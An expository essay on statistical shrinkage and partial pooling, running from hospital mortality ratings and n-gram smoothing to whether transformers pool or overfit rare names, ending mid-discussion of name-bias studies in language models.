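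Pericchi and Pérez (2011), in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, trace what they call the Clemente problem to the normal prior, which moves every player's estimate the same proportion of the way to the mean, however extreme he is. Assuming a larger variance between players doesn't solve this, because it reduces shrinkage for ordinary players too. They instead use priors with heavier tails, under which exceptional players are less improbable. With a double exponential prior, the shift toward the mean levels off as a player becomes more extreme, much as in limited translation. With a Cauchy prior, whose tails are heavier still, the shift eventually gets smaller, so the estimate for a sufficiently extreme player stays close to his own average. On the baseball data, their best models also reduced prediction error by up to 7%.

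Pericchi and Pérez also prove that a statistician can reach the same estimates by keeping the normal prior and penalising errors about exceptional players more heavily. So nobody could tell from the estimates alone whether the statistician thinks exceptional players are common or just cares more about getting them right.

### Lists that make groups look alike

Shrunken estimates vary less than the true values, as the previous section noted, which matters whenever someone reads them as a list. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 names with 100 mentions each and wants to know how many have an unfavourable rate above 15%. In the example, the true number is about 48, but the direct estimates would put about 119 names above 15% and the shrunken estimates about 9.

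Shrinkage compresses the estimates more when data are scarce. With four mentions per name, the shrunken estimates have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, compared with 3 points for the true rates. If one group's names are mostly rare and another's mostly frequent, the first group will look far more uniform in a list of shrunken estimates, even if the true rates vary equally in both groups.

Louis (1984), in *Estimating a Population of Parameter Values Using Bayes and Empirical Bayes Methods*, proposed a remedy, now known as constrained Bayes. It chooses the estimates with the smallest expected squared error among those whose mean and spread match what the data imply about the true values. Ghosh (1992), in *Constrained Bayes Estimation with Applications*, extended it beyond the normal model. In practice, the statistician computes the usual shrunken estimates and then stretches them away from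 their common average until their spread is right. When all units have equally noisy data and there are many of them, this amounts to replacing the pooling weight w with its square root:

constrained estimate = √w × y + (1 − √w) × m

For names with 100 mentions, the weight rises from 0.5 to 0.71. The typical error rises from 2.1 points to 2.3, still well below the 3.0 of the direct estimates, and the list has the right spread. But if every name had four mentions, the weight would rise from 0.04 to 0.20 and the typical error from 2.9 points to 3.8. Ignoring the mentions and giving every name the average would produce a smaller error, 3 points.

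An alternative is to report the spread separately. Walters recommends using the estimated distribution of true values to answer questions about variation, and using the shrunken estimates only to predict individual units. A reader needs the distribution to tell whether a source exaggerates or flattens group differences, and the shrunken estimate to get the best guess about a particular name.

### The dispute over US hospital ratings

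Medicare, the US public health insurer for older people, began publishing hospitals' death rates within 30 days of a heart attack on its Hospital Compare website in 2007. Many hospitals treat few such patients, so the website shrinks each hospital's rate, adjusted for how sick its patients were, toward a single national mean. Silber (2019) calculated in *When Public Reporting Misleads the Public* that the smallest fifth of hospitals get a weight of only about 0.05 on their own data. Even very large hospitals generally get less than 0.5.

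So small hospitals look average on the website. But many studies have found that hospitals treating fewer patients have higher death rates, even for similar patients. Silber and his colleagues reported in 2010 that patients at the smallest fifth of hospitals were 50% more likely to die than those at the largest fifth. A single small hospital has too few patients to show that it differs from the average, but combining data from many small hospitals is enough to show that they differ as a group.

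George, Ročková and colleagues (2015), in *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting*, tested the website's model on this point. They fitted it to two years of Medicare records and checked its predictions against the following six months. In those six months, 1,302 heart attack patients went to the 747 hospitals with the fewest such cases, at most 23 in three years. The researchers matched each of these patients with five similar patients from the busiest hospitals. They compared actual death rates with those predicted by the website's model and by three versions whose target varied with the number of patients.

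| | Fewest cases | Most cases, matched patients |
|---|---|---|
| Observed death rate | 28.3% | 19.8% |
| Predicted with one national target | 23.1% | 21.6% |
| Predicted with targets that vary with volume | 28.4–29.7% | 20.7–21.0% |

With a single target, the model missed most of the gap between the two kinds of hospital. The target also affects which hospitals a model flags as having unusually high mortality. According to Silber, the website's model would flag 30 of 4,396 hospitals, and a model that includes hospital characteristics would flag 1,028.

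In their 2012 report for Medicare, Ash and colleagues had already considered the earlier criticism. They defended shrinkage, noting that a hospital with two heart attack patients can only have an observed death rate of 0%, 50% or 100%, while its true rate almost certainly lies between 5% and 25%. They also agreed that a single national target might be wrong, and called it a top priority to evaluate targets that depend on hospital characteristics. They took no side on whether the number of patients should be one of those characteristics, but gave three reasons for caution.

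One objection was that a target for small hospitals would be unfair to the good ones, because it would make them look worse than they are. Silber replies that peer-group targets are less biased on average, and that the present method reports small hospitals as average however good or bad they are. This is the same argument as the one over statistical discrimination, applied to hospitals instead of people. The objection seems weaker here, since a hospital's claim to be treated as an individual can't outweigh its patients' interest in an accurate figure. Still, a good small hospital could lose patients because of how other small hospitals perform. Ash and colleagues suggest adding more characteristics to the target, which would help where those characteristics identify the good small hospitals.

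The committee also worried that low volume might result from poor quality, if patients avoid hospitals with bad reputations. It suggested using patient numbers from earlier years, or the number of beds, instead. George and colleagues later found that the number of beds in 2008, before their study period, was also strongly associated with mortality.

It is harder to dismiss the concern that low volume may be a sign of inadequate adjustment for patients' health. Before matching, patients at the smallest hospitals were older (84 years on average, compared with 78) and had a higher predicted risk of death (22%, compared with 13%). Matching removed these differences, but could not remove any that were not recorded. George and colleagues accept this, and say they have not shown that low volume causes deaths. Their test shows that the single target predicts badly, but not how much of the excess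 mortality is due to the hospitals' care.

The website reports the ratio of a hospital's estimated deaths to the deaths expected nationally for similar patients. Hospital characteristics may help to estimate the first number, but both sides agree that they should not be used to calculate the second. Otherwise the ratings would compare small hospitals only with other small hospitals, and one with high mortality could look normal.

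Silber also proposes changing the website's wording. For a hospital with too few patients, the website could state that it has no stable estimate and then give the results for similar hospitals. Patients would then know that the figure describes a group, not the hospital they looked up.

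## Whether pretraining pools or overfits rare contexts

A language model predicts the next word from the words before it, called the context. Most long contexts are rare, so a model has few examples of each to learn from, just as a statistician has little data on a name that appears four times. Early language models handled this with explicit shrinkage formulas. Neural models have no such formula, so any pooling they do must come from training.

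### Models that pooled by design

An n-gram model estimates the probability of the next word from counts of short word sequences. Goodman (2001), in *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling*, imagines a training text that contains "party on" 20 times. "Tuesday" never follows it, and "Stan" follows it once, in a mention of Stan Chen's birthday. Raw counts give "Tuesday" a probability of zero, which is too low, and "Stan" a probability of 1/20, which is far too high.

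In 1980 Jelinek and Mercer proposed averaging the estimates from a longer and a shorter context:

estimate = λ × (rate after "party on") + (1 − λ) × (rate after "on")

This is a shrinkage estimate with the shorter context as its target. *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language* describes a version that sets λ according to how often the longer context occurs, so λ acts as the pooling weight.

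Katz's method of 1987, called back-off, uses the shorter context only for words that have never followed the longer one. It also discounts the sequences that did occur. If n₁ sequences occur once, n₂ occur twice and so on, a sequence seen r times counts as

(r + 1) × nᵣ₊₁ / nᵣ

If 1,000 sequences appear once and 400 appear twice, Good-Turing smoothing lowers the count of a sequence seen once from 1 to 2 × 400 / 1,000 = 0.8. Robbins used the same formula in one of the first empirical Bayes estimators.

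Kneser–Ney smoothing subtracts a fixed discount D from every count and gives the freed probability to the target. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the target's share is

D × (number of different words seen after the context) / (number of times the context occurs)

If D is 0.75 and eight different words follow the 20 occurrences of "party on", the target gets 30% of the weight. If the phrase occurred 2,000 times with 80 different followers, the target would get 3%.

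The method also changes the target. "Francisco" is a common word, but it nearly always follows "San", so its overall frequency is a poor guide to whether it will follow "on". Kneser–Ney therefore counts how many different words precede it, rather than how often it occurs. The same reasoning supports counting a widely copied article only once.

Goodman reports that back-off does poorly on sequences seen once or twice, because it ignores the shorter context when the longer one's counts are least reliable. Interpolated Kneser–Ney always combines the two contexts, and it or a minor variation on it beat every other method in the comparisons he cites. *Scalable Text Mining with Sparse Generative Models* (2016) calls it the standard for over a decade. In 2006 Yee Whye Teh interpreted it as a hierarchical Bayesian model, in which each context's word probabilities have a prior centred on those of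 the next shorter context. *Probabilistic Modelling of Morphologically Rich Languages* (2015) notes that his approach shares some of Kneser–Ney's principles but is easier to modify.

### An artificial language with known probabilities

Most modern language models are transformers, neural networks that use the same parameters (adjustable numbers) for all contexts. Kapatsinski (2026), in *Transformers perform adaptive partial pooling*, gives two reasons to doubt that they pool. They are large enough to memorise their training text, and repeated passes over that text make even rare contexts familiar. But a network starts out treating all contexts much alike and separates them only gradually, as it learns from its prediction errors.

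Kapatsinski invented a language of three-word strings to compare a transformer's estimates with the true probabilities. The first word is one of 110 new tokens, the middle word is X or Y, and the last word is A or B. Ten of the first words appear only before one of the middle words, and the other hundred appear only before the other. For a typical first word, the probability of A is 73% after Y and 27% after X. Each first word shifts this group probability by a random amount. At the lowest level of variation he tried, a first word one standard deviation above the Y average makes A 88% likely, and one a standard deviation below makes it 50% likely. A few first words are common and most are rare.

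For each setting, Kapatsinski generated 50 datasets of 1,000 strings. He trained GPT-2, which OpenAI had pretrained on web text and released in 2019, on each dataset. He also fitted a hierarchical regression, the usual statistical tool for partial pooling, to the same data. The regression is a demanding standard because the language follows its assumptions exactly.

After one epoch (one full pass through the data), GPT-2 had learned the difference between X and Y but made much the same predictions for every first word in a group, which is close to complete pooling. By epoch 20, its predictions for each first word relied mainly on that word's own data.

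Between these extremes, GPT-2 responded to the same features of the data as the regression. It relied more on the group when the first word was rare, and at epoch 11 this effect was nearly twice as strong as in the regression. It relied less on the group when first words within the group behaved differently from one another, with similar coefficients for the two methods (−0.53 for GPT-2 and −0.59 for the regression). Both also relied more on groups with many distinct first words, though the effect was weaker in GPT-2. The textbook pooling weight has no term for the number of units, but Kapatsinski points out that a hundred similar contexts are better evidence than ten about how another one will behave.

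GPT-2's probabilities were closest to the true ones at epoch 11, about when frequency had its largest effect on pooling. After that, the fit got worse. By epoch 40, that effect was no longer statistically significant, although some reliance on the group lasted until epoch 50. Even at its best, GPT-2 did not quite match the regression.

A toy model of gradual learning shows why repeated passes over the training data weaken pooling. Suppose that, in the earlier example of names in favourable and unfavourable contexts, a learner starts every name at the overall average of 10%, and each mention moves its estimate for that name one hundredth of the way toward what the mention shows. The weight on the name's own record is then 1 − 0.99^(mentions × passes).

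| Mentions | Best weight | Weight after 1 pass | Weight after 10 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 900 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

After one pass, the estimate for the name with four mentions, two of them unfavourable, is about 11.6%, almost the same as the statistician's 11.5%. After ten passes, it rises to about 23%. Ten passes over four mentions have the same effect as one pass over forty, although the repeats add no new information.

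The toy model also shows that a frequency effect is weak evidence of partial pooling, since any learner that updates a little on each example will give common contexts more weight. But the toy model's weights don't depend on how much names actually differ, whereas GPT-2's did. This is better evidence that GPT-2's training resembles a statistician's partial pooling.

### Repeated text in real pretraining

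Kapatsinski's experiment made up to 50 passes over 1,000 short strings, which is far from ordinary pretraining. Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024), in *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, note that developers of large models typically make a single pass over the training text. In a single pass, a rare passage repeats only if the text contains copies of it.

This practice is changing. Computing power for training is growing faster than the supply of good text, according to *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026). *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) predicts that developers will have to reuse a fixed body of text for many epochs.

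Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared models trained on repeated text with models of the same size trained on fresh text. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after four or five epochs when training was short, and after about ten when the model saw 300 tokens per parameter.

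Larger models do best with fewer repetitions of the same text. When Chai and Xiong held the amount of text fixed, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to four for one with 2 billion. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), which used only 200 million tokens of text, too many epochs or too many parameters made predictions worse. Even after tuning, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

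These results suggest that a few passes over a very large text do little harm on average. But they don't show what happens to rare names, because all of these experiments measure average prediction error over large amounts of text. A rare name contributes almost nothing to that average, so a model could overfit it while the average still improves.

Uneven repetition is a further risk. Chai and Xiong found that concentrating repeats on fewer passages made predictions worse, even with the same total counts. They worked with deduplicated text, but copied articles create this pattern in raw web text. If a name appears mainly in one widely copied story, the model trains on that story many times, even when the developers intend only one pass.

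Repetition is also common in supervised fine-tuning. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that, for the same number of updates, many passes over a small set of long worked solutions could work better than one pass over a larger set. That comparison measured success at solving problems, not whether estimates for rare names improved. The GPT-2 experiment also used fine-tuning, so its cautionary result about repetition probably applies more directly to this stage than to pretraining.

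### When memorising a single case is right

Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that a learner sometimes has to memorise rare cases to be accurate. He counts an example's label as memorised if the learner gets it right after training on the full dataset but probably wouldn't if that example were left out.

His argument treats data as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as bird species photographed from different angles. Some are common, and a long tail are rare. In a sample of n examples, many subpopulations will appear exactly once. Some of these make up roughly one in n of all cases, so memorising the label will help when they come up again. Others are so rare that memorising them gains almost nothing. One example isn't enough to tell which kind it came from, so an accurate learner has to memorise both.

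Feldman turns this into a bound on the learner's expected error:

error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × (expected number of one-off examples the learner gets wrong)

Here τ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that appeared exactly once in the sample. His numerical example has 50,000 subpopulations, with frequencies proportional to one over their rank, and n = 50,000 training examples. About 17% of the examples are then the only one from their subpopulation, and each of these that the learner fails to fit adds at least 0.47/n to its error. With ten equally common labels, the best achievable error rate is about 15%, and a learner that does not fit these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

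The argument assumes that labels contain little noise. Feldman's basic model has none, and every member of a subpopulation has the same label. He extends it to mislabelled data, provided the observed label is still the most likely. The extra error from not memorising is then proportional to that label's margin over the alternatives. If a mislabelled example belongs to a common subpopulation, the other examples show the right label, and memorising the wrong one can do harm. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, likewise warns that memorising errors may hurt a model when the noise rate is high.

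Feldman's result is compatible with shrinkage. When observations of a unit contain no noise, the shrinkage estimate gives full weight to the unit's own data even after a single observation, which amounts to memorising it. In the name example, noise within a name was 100 times the real variation between names, so one mention gets a weight of about 1%.

Language contains both kinds of quantity. A person has one birthplace, and a reliable sentence stating it is worth memorising. A report that a man with a rare name was arrested is evidence about him, but almost no evidence about other people with that name. A model could therefore be right to memorise the report and still overfit the name, if it comes to associate everyone who shares the name with arrest.

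Researchers disagree about how much noise ordinary text contains. Kapatsinski accepts that errors are rare, but replies that writers often choose between several suitable words, and that this choice is a random draw. He also concedes that many choices are polarised, with most contexts always taking one form and a few always taking another, so a single observation may be enough to tell which form a context takes. When he made the two groups in his language much more polarised, GPT-2 came closer to the regression (about 93% accuracy against 96%), but its fit still declined after roughly ten epochs.

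The scoring also differs, because Feldman counts wrong labels, whereas pretraining scores the probability a model gives to each next word. Suppose the true chance of A is 60%. A learner that has seen A once loses no accuracy by always guessing A. But if it gives A a probability of 99%, its average pretraining penalty (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that occurred) is almost three times what it would be if it gave A 60%.

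### Two distortions that resemble pooling

If models must memorise rare examples to be accurate on them, then limiting memorisation should hurt rare groups most. Feldman uses this to explain why training methods that protect privacy by limiting the influence of single examples lose more accuracy on less well represented groups. Weight decay, which is routine in language-model training, also limits memorisation by pulling every parameter slightly toward zero at each step.

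Pinto and colleagues trained four models of 270 million to 3 billion parameters on film reviews, with different amounts of weight decay. Raising weight decay from 0 to 1 increased the average loss, a measure of prediction error, from 0.051 to 0.068. An average that counts every distinct token equally, and so mostly reflects rare tokens, rose from 0.066 to 0.163. Developers who track only the ordinary average would miss most of the increase in loss on rare tokens.

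The experiment measured loss on the training text, where the models predicted almost 99% of tokens correctly. Even good shrinkage would raise that loss, because a pooled estimate doesn't reproduce the chance details of four mentions. The results therefore show that weight decay affects rare tokens more, but not that it made predictions about new text worse. Strong weight decay also helps when text is repeated. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, it cut overfitting by about 70%.

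Partial pooling would move a rare surname toward the average behaviour of surnames, which is a useful guess. Weight decay instead pulls parameters toward zero, which is just the origin of their scale. In the simplified theory that Pinto and colleagues use, a token below a certain frequency gets no learned representation, and the threshold rises with weight decay. Weight decay could amount to pooling if a network stored a name as a group average plus a separate difference, because pulling the difference toward zero would pull the name toward its group. The film-review experiment doesn't test whether networks do this.

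The second distortion comes from the optimizer, the rule that turns prediction errors into parameter changes. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) analyses Adam and related methods, which developers use for most language models. Training lowers a rare token's predicted probability a little at every step where the token doesn't appear and raises it a lot when it does. Under the simplest optimizer, these changes balance when the predicted probability equals the token's true frequency.

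Adaptive optimizers divide each push by a running average of recent push sizes. That average is largest just after the token appears, so the division weakens the upward push most. The downward pushes grow stronger as the average fades. For a token that appears at regular intervals, Kar derives the probability at which training settles under one such optimizer, RMSProp:

settled probability / true frequency = κ / (2 × (e^(κ/2) − 1))

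Here κ is the number of training steps between a token's appearances, divided by the number of steps over which the running average fades, which is 20 with a common setting. A token that appears once every 20 steps therefore has κ = 1, and its estimated frequency settles at 77% of the true value.

Kar's formula covers a single parameter under regular arrivals, and his experiments are small. When arrivals were random and κ exceeded about 2, the bias was larger than the formula predicts. He also trained a small language model on an artificial language with 2,048 tokens. Under Adam, the model typically predicted the rarest tokens at about 7% of their true frequency. Making the running average fade over 1,000 steps instead of 20 almost removed the bias.

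Whether the effect is measurable in large language models remains open. Kar expects it to matter in pretraining only for extremely rare tokens, because each batch contains millions of tokens and so includes most of the vocabulary at nearly every step. With four million tokens per batch and the 20-step setting, κ exceeds 1 only for tokens that occur fewer than about 31,000 times in a training text the size of OLMo 7B's. Many rare names are less frequent than that, but tokenizers usually split them into more common fragments. Fine-tuning uses much smaller batches, which puts more of the vocabulary at risk.

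This bias also lacks an informative target, since it always pushes a rare token's probability down, however common similar tokens are. It doesn't depend on the amount of evidence either. If the training text doubled in size with the same proportions, pooling would give more weight to each unit's own data, but Kar's ratio would stay the same because the token would still appear at the same intervals.

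Both distortions mainly concern how well a model predicts a rare token, whereas Kapatsinski measured what a model predicts after a rare token. A model that produces the name Emilee too rarely might still make sensible predictions about a person called Emilee.

### Transformers as empirical Bayes estimators

Transformers can also learn shrinkage as a task. In *Solving Empirical Bayes via Transformers*, Anzo Teh, Jabbour and Polyanskiy (2025) trained very small transformers, with about 25,600 parameters, to estimate the hidden rate behind each of 512 artificial counts. The distribution of the rates changed from one training case to the next, so the best estimate for a count of 5 depended on the other 511 counts in its case.

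The researchers then fixed the transformers' parameters and applied the models to real data. The transformers predicted hockey players' goals from the previous season, baseball players' hits from the first fifth of a season, and word frequencies in nearly 18,000 books from about the first 2,000 words of each. The table shows how much three methods reduced the typical error compared with the raw counts.

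| | Robbins's formula | Best classical method | Larger transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hockey goals | −30.6% | 3.2% | 3.5% |
| Baseball hits | −32.8% | 4.3% | 4.6% |
| Word frequencies | −4.6% | 10.8% | 11.4% |

The transformer's lead over the best classical method was statistically clear for baseball, but not for hockey players as a whole or for books. The transformer was also almost 100 times faster. Robbins's formula, which has the same form as Katz's discount, did worse than the raw counts because it is unstable when few units share a count.

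Cannella, Teh and colleagues (*Universal priors*, 2026) explain how one fixed network can adapt to distributions that were absent from its training. If the training cases cover a wide enough variety of distributions, the best predictor has to infer the current distribution from the whole input before estimating any single rate. They prove that such a predictor performs nearly as well as a statistician who knows the true distribution. The proof assumes that the transformer approximates this ideal predictor, an assumption they checked numerically.

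They also found that a transformer trained on 512 counts at a time and then given 2,048 behaves roughly as if each count provided only a quarter of the evidence about the distribution that it actually does. Its error stays low but eventually stops falling as the input grows.

Researchers call this in-context learning, because the network uses data in its input without changing its parameters. Pretraining instead builds up associations with a name in the parameters over many separate updates, and the network never receives all the mentions of comparable names together. Teh and colleagues also supplied the true rates as training answers and rewarded estimates close to them, whereas pretraining supplies only the next token. Their results show that the architecture can represent a good shrinkage rule, but they don't establish that pretraining applies one to what it stores. A recruiter's prompt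 usually contains one CV, not 512 comparable records, so anything a model infers from the applicant's name has to come from the associations stored in pretraining.

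## What is known about rare names in language models

Kapatsinski could measure how well GPT-2 pooled because he had invented the language and knew its true probabilities. Nobody knows what a well-calibrated model should associate with each real name. But noise and slant produce different patterns across a large set of names, and researchers can look for those patterns.

### What overfitting predicts

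If many names each appear n times in the training text and a model reproduces each name's observed rate, the variance of its estimates across names is τ² + σ²/n, where τ² is the real variance between names and σ²/n is the sampling noise. If the model instead pools with the ideal weight w, the variance is only w × τ². The table shows the resulting standard deviations across names, in percentage points, for the earlier example, in which the true unfavourable rates have a standard deviation of 3 points.

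| Mentions per name | True rates | Estimates without pooling | Estimates with partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.0 | 15.3 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 900 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.8 |

If a model overfits, a group's rare names should scatter widely around the group's mean, with some looking much better than is warranted and others much worse. If it uses partial pooling, the rarest names should look almost identical.

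Noise barely changes the average across many names. If 100 names have four mentions each, the average of their unpooled estimates will typically be within a point or two of the true average. So if a group's rare names consistently have worse associations than its frequent ones, noise does not explain the difference. The most likely cause is slant in what people write about those names, although people with rare names may also differ from the rest of the group.

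Pooling can shift a group's mean only toward the target. If a group's names average 14% and are shrunk toward the overall mean of 10%, names with four mentions will average about 10.2% and names with 900 mentions about 13.6%. In a group that writers describe unfavourably, pooling toward the overall mean makes rare names look better than frequent ones.

These predictions assume that the measurement itself doesn't depend on how common a word is. That assumption fails for some popular measures of bias.

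### The 2021 evidence for overfitting

The claim that language models overfit rare names comes largely from Wolfe and Caliskan, who examined the early models BERT, GPT-2, T5 and XLNet. They collected 1,000 Reddit sentences containing the name Taylor and replaced Taylor with each of their 3,757 names, so every name appeared in the same sentences. For example, "I saw Taylor last week" became "I saw Latisha last week".

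Their first measure, self-similarity, is the average similarity between the 1,000 vectors a model produces for one name. A high value means the surrounding sentence hardly affects how the model represents the name. Rarer names tended to have higher self-similarity in all four models. The rank correlations between frequency and self-similarity, on a scale from −1 to 1, ranged from −.523 to −.763.

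The second measure compares those vectors with the name's starting representation, before the model has processed any context. Wolfe and Caliskan found that rare names ended up further from their starting point in every layer they examined except GPT-2's first. They reasoned that a name the model had barely learned would stay close to its starting point, so they took the two results together as a sign that the model was pushing rare names toward the few contexts it had memorized.

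Heavy pooling could produce the same two results. If a model has learned almost nothing about the name Latisha except that it resembles other Black women's names, it might move the name's vector from its starting point to the same generic position in every sentence. Self-similarity would then be high because the model was relying on the group, not because it had memorised contexts.

Comparing the vectors of different names in the same sentence would help distinguish overfitting from pooling. Two rare names from one group should have quite different vectors under overfitting, because each reflects the few passages in which that name appears, but similar vectors under pooling. Self-similarity can't show this because it compares each name only with itself.

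Another test is to retrain the model on a different sample of text. Associations that come from a few chance passages should change, while pooled or slanted ones should mostly remain. Wolfe and Caliskan describe such an experiment by Brunet and colleagues (2019), who removed parts of the training text for GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. The vectors for rare words changed most. This is good evidence of noise in GloVe, but it doesn't show whether models like GPT-2 have the same problem.

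The effect of a name's frequency is also hard to separate from that of tokenization. In BERT, the rank correlation between a name's frequency and whether it had its own token was .835. Names split into several tokens were more self-similar than single-token names in nearly every comparison, with averages of .974 and .810 in GPT-2's output layer. Each piece of a split name always has the other pieces in its context, which might raise self-similarity regardless of the name's frequency.

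### Frequency and unpleasantness

Wolfe and Caliskan also measured whether each name's vector was closer to pleasant or unpleasant words. The table gives the rank correlation between frequency and pleasantness across non-white names. A positive figure means rarer names tended to have vectors closer to the unpleasant words.

| Word lists | BERT | GPT-2 | T5 | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 words | .492 | −.011 | .020 | −.139 |
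| 8 words | −.021 | −.022 | .229 | .020 |

The paper's abstract reports the .492 figure for BERT. That relationship disappears with the shorter word lists, and GPT-2 shows no relationship with either set of lists. If rare names generally had worse associations, the choice of words should not matter this much.

Even the .492 correlation between name frequency and pleasantness isn't evidence of noise, because it describes a shift in average pleasantness. Overfitting would make some rare names unusually pleasant and others unusually unpleasant, with little correlation overall. The correlation also combines Black, Hispanic and Asian names, which differ in how common they are. A difference in pleasantness between these groups could therefore produce a correlation that doesn't exist within any of them.

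In BERT, the more frequent a woman's name was, the more strongly it was associated with family rather than career (a correlation of −.553). The correlation was weaker in XLNet (−.333) and almost absent in GPT-2 and T5. Wolfe and Caliskan conclude that frequent exposure to a female name reinforces the stereotype. Shrinkage toward the average of all names would produce the same pattern, since the model would treat a rare woman's name as less distinctively female.

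### Bias scores that depend on word frequency

The pleasantness measure is known to be sensitive to word frequency. People use positive words more often than negative ones, and methods that turn words into vectors tend to place words of similar frequency near each other. A rare name can therefore end up close to unpleasant words just because both are rare.

Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, used 1.12 billion tweets from 214 US metropolitan areas to train a set of word vectors for each area. They then measured how much more strongly the vectors associated Black names than white names with unpleasantness. These scores correlated at 0.23 with residents' average results on a test of implicit racial bias. After the researchers controlled for how often Black names appeared in each area's tweets, the correlation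 dropped to 0.06 and was no longer statistically significant. The same happened with four other measures, including residential segregation. They concluded that the score was mostly a noisy measure of how rare Black names were.

That conclusion rests on a regression, which can't fully separate an artefact of rarity from real differences between places, because Black names are rarer where fewer Black people live. An experiment with scrambled text is more decisive. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) randomly shuffled all the words of English Wikipedia, which preserves each word's frequency but destroys its associations. Two standard measures of gender bias still rated frequent words as more male, probably because "he" appears 11.8 million times in Wikipedia and "she" only 3.5 million, so frequent words are closer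 in frequency to "he".

Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, deleted sentences containing "he" until the word appeared only about 10,000 times. With GloVe, this made "war" and "battle" look more female than "hostess", although the remaining sentences were unchanged. Scores for ethnicity and wealth also changed when the researchers varied the frequency of "European" or "poor".

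The 2023 study also tested a simpler score, which compares how often a word appears near female words and near male words. The score's average hardly changed with word frequency, but its scatter grew as words became rarer. The theory predicts this pattern for direct estimates without pooling. So sampling noise appears in ordinary text when the score is based on simple counts, while vector-based scores can also introduce a shift in the average.

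All three studies used older methods with one fixed vector per word. BERT's vectors change with the sentence, but Wolfe and Caliskan cite work showing that frequency distorts them too. Some of the .492 may therefore be an artefact, and training BERT on shuffled text would show how much.

### Names with and without their own token

Nayeem and Rafiei studied newer models and avoided fixed lists of pleasant words. They also compared 12 tokenizers and found large differences in how many names are a single token. DeepSeek's tokenizer has single tokens for 4,998 of the roughly 500,000 names, and Aya's has them for 20,020. Only 4,052 names are a single token in all 12.

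The gap between Black and white names is one of several that remain after adjusting for length and for frequency in voter records. Hispanic names had 0.47 times the odds of white names of having a single token in at least one tokenizer. Asian and Pacific Islander names had 1.55 times the odds of white names, so tokenizers don't disadvantage all minority names. Men's names had 3.36 times the odds of women's names.

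To test whether the number of tokens in a name matters inside a model, Nayeem and Rafiei built 200 pairs of names. One name in each pair is a single token in the open model families Qwen, Llama and Ministral, while the other takes two or three tokens in all of them. Both names come from the same ethnic and gender group and are similar in length, frequency among voters, and how strongly they suggest the group.

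The researchers put each name into prompts about a fellowship applicant, a job applicant, a patient and a loan applicant. The two people in each pair had identical records. Each prompt ended by asking for one adjective describing the person. The researchers measured the probabilities of certain adjectives at a layer partway through the model and weighted each adjective by its strength. "Excellent" counts as 5.00 toward a fellowship applicant's score, "promising" as 0.94 and "lacking" as −3.13. For patients, a higher score means greater medical concern.

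They used half the pairs to choose the adjectives and the layer, and the other half to measure the gaps. In the table, a positive figure means the single-token name scored higher.

| Prompt | Qwen | Llama | Ministral | Average | Average at the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship (promise) | 0.366 | 0.026 | 0.001 | 0.131 | −0.027 |
| Hiring (competence) | 0.200 | 0.013 | 0.004 | 0.072 | −0.100 |
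| Clinical (concern) | 0.170 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.059 | −0.213 |
| Lending (trustworthiness) | 0.154 | 0.002 | −0.003 | 0.051 | 0.081 |

Qwen accounts for over 90% of each average intermediate gap. The gaps are also modest, because without the weights a single token moves only 2 to 3 percentage points of probability toward the adjectives that raise the score.

The last column matters more to anyone using the models, because it applies the same score to the probabilities from which a model picks its next word. In that column, the hiring and clinical gaps reverse, the fellowship gap is indistinguishable from zero, and only the lending gap keeps its direction. A job applicant whose name has its own token scores as slightly more competent in the middle of the network but slightly less competent at the end. Nayeem and Rafiei present their measure as describing internal processing, and the reversal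 is a good reason not to read it as a measure of how models treat applicants.

Post-training can also change the gaps. In the base version of Qwen, the clinical gap was 1.539, far larger than any other. In the post-trained version it was −0.056, while the fellowship gap grew from almost nothing to 0.326. The researchers read the two versions at different layers, so this comparison mixes the effects of training and depth. Llama's gaps, which they read at the same layer in both versions, stayed small.

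The gaps are systematic. Subtracting the average gap among the first 100 pairs removed 73% to 97% of the average gap among the other 100. Chance associations with particular names would not carry over to new names, so the effect is a shift in the mean rather than the scatter that overfitting would produce.

The confidence interval for Qwen's fellowship gap implies that the gap varies across pairs with a standard deviation of about 0.53, which is larger than the average gap of 0.37. But each pair's gap combines the variation of two names, so we can't tell from this figure whether split names vary more than single-token ones.

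Nayeem and Rafiei matched names by how many Florida voters have them, but they acknowledge that they could not observe how often each name appeared in pretraining. Tokenizers give single tokens to strings that are common in text, so if two names have equally many voters, the one with its own token is probably more common in text, perhaps because a celebrity, fictional character or place shares it. The gap could come from that extra text, from the tokenization or from both. The names in a pair may also differ in what they suggest about age or class.

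An earlier paper, *Nichelle and Nancy* (2023), separated the effects of tokenization and group membership in BERT. An and Rudinger put 686 names into multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations, where the name should not affect the answer. For each name, they recorded how often the model chose a wrong answer containing a particular word, such as "violent". This gave every name a profile covering hundreds of words.

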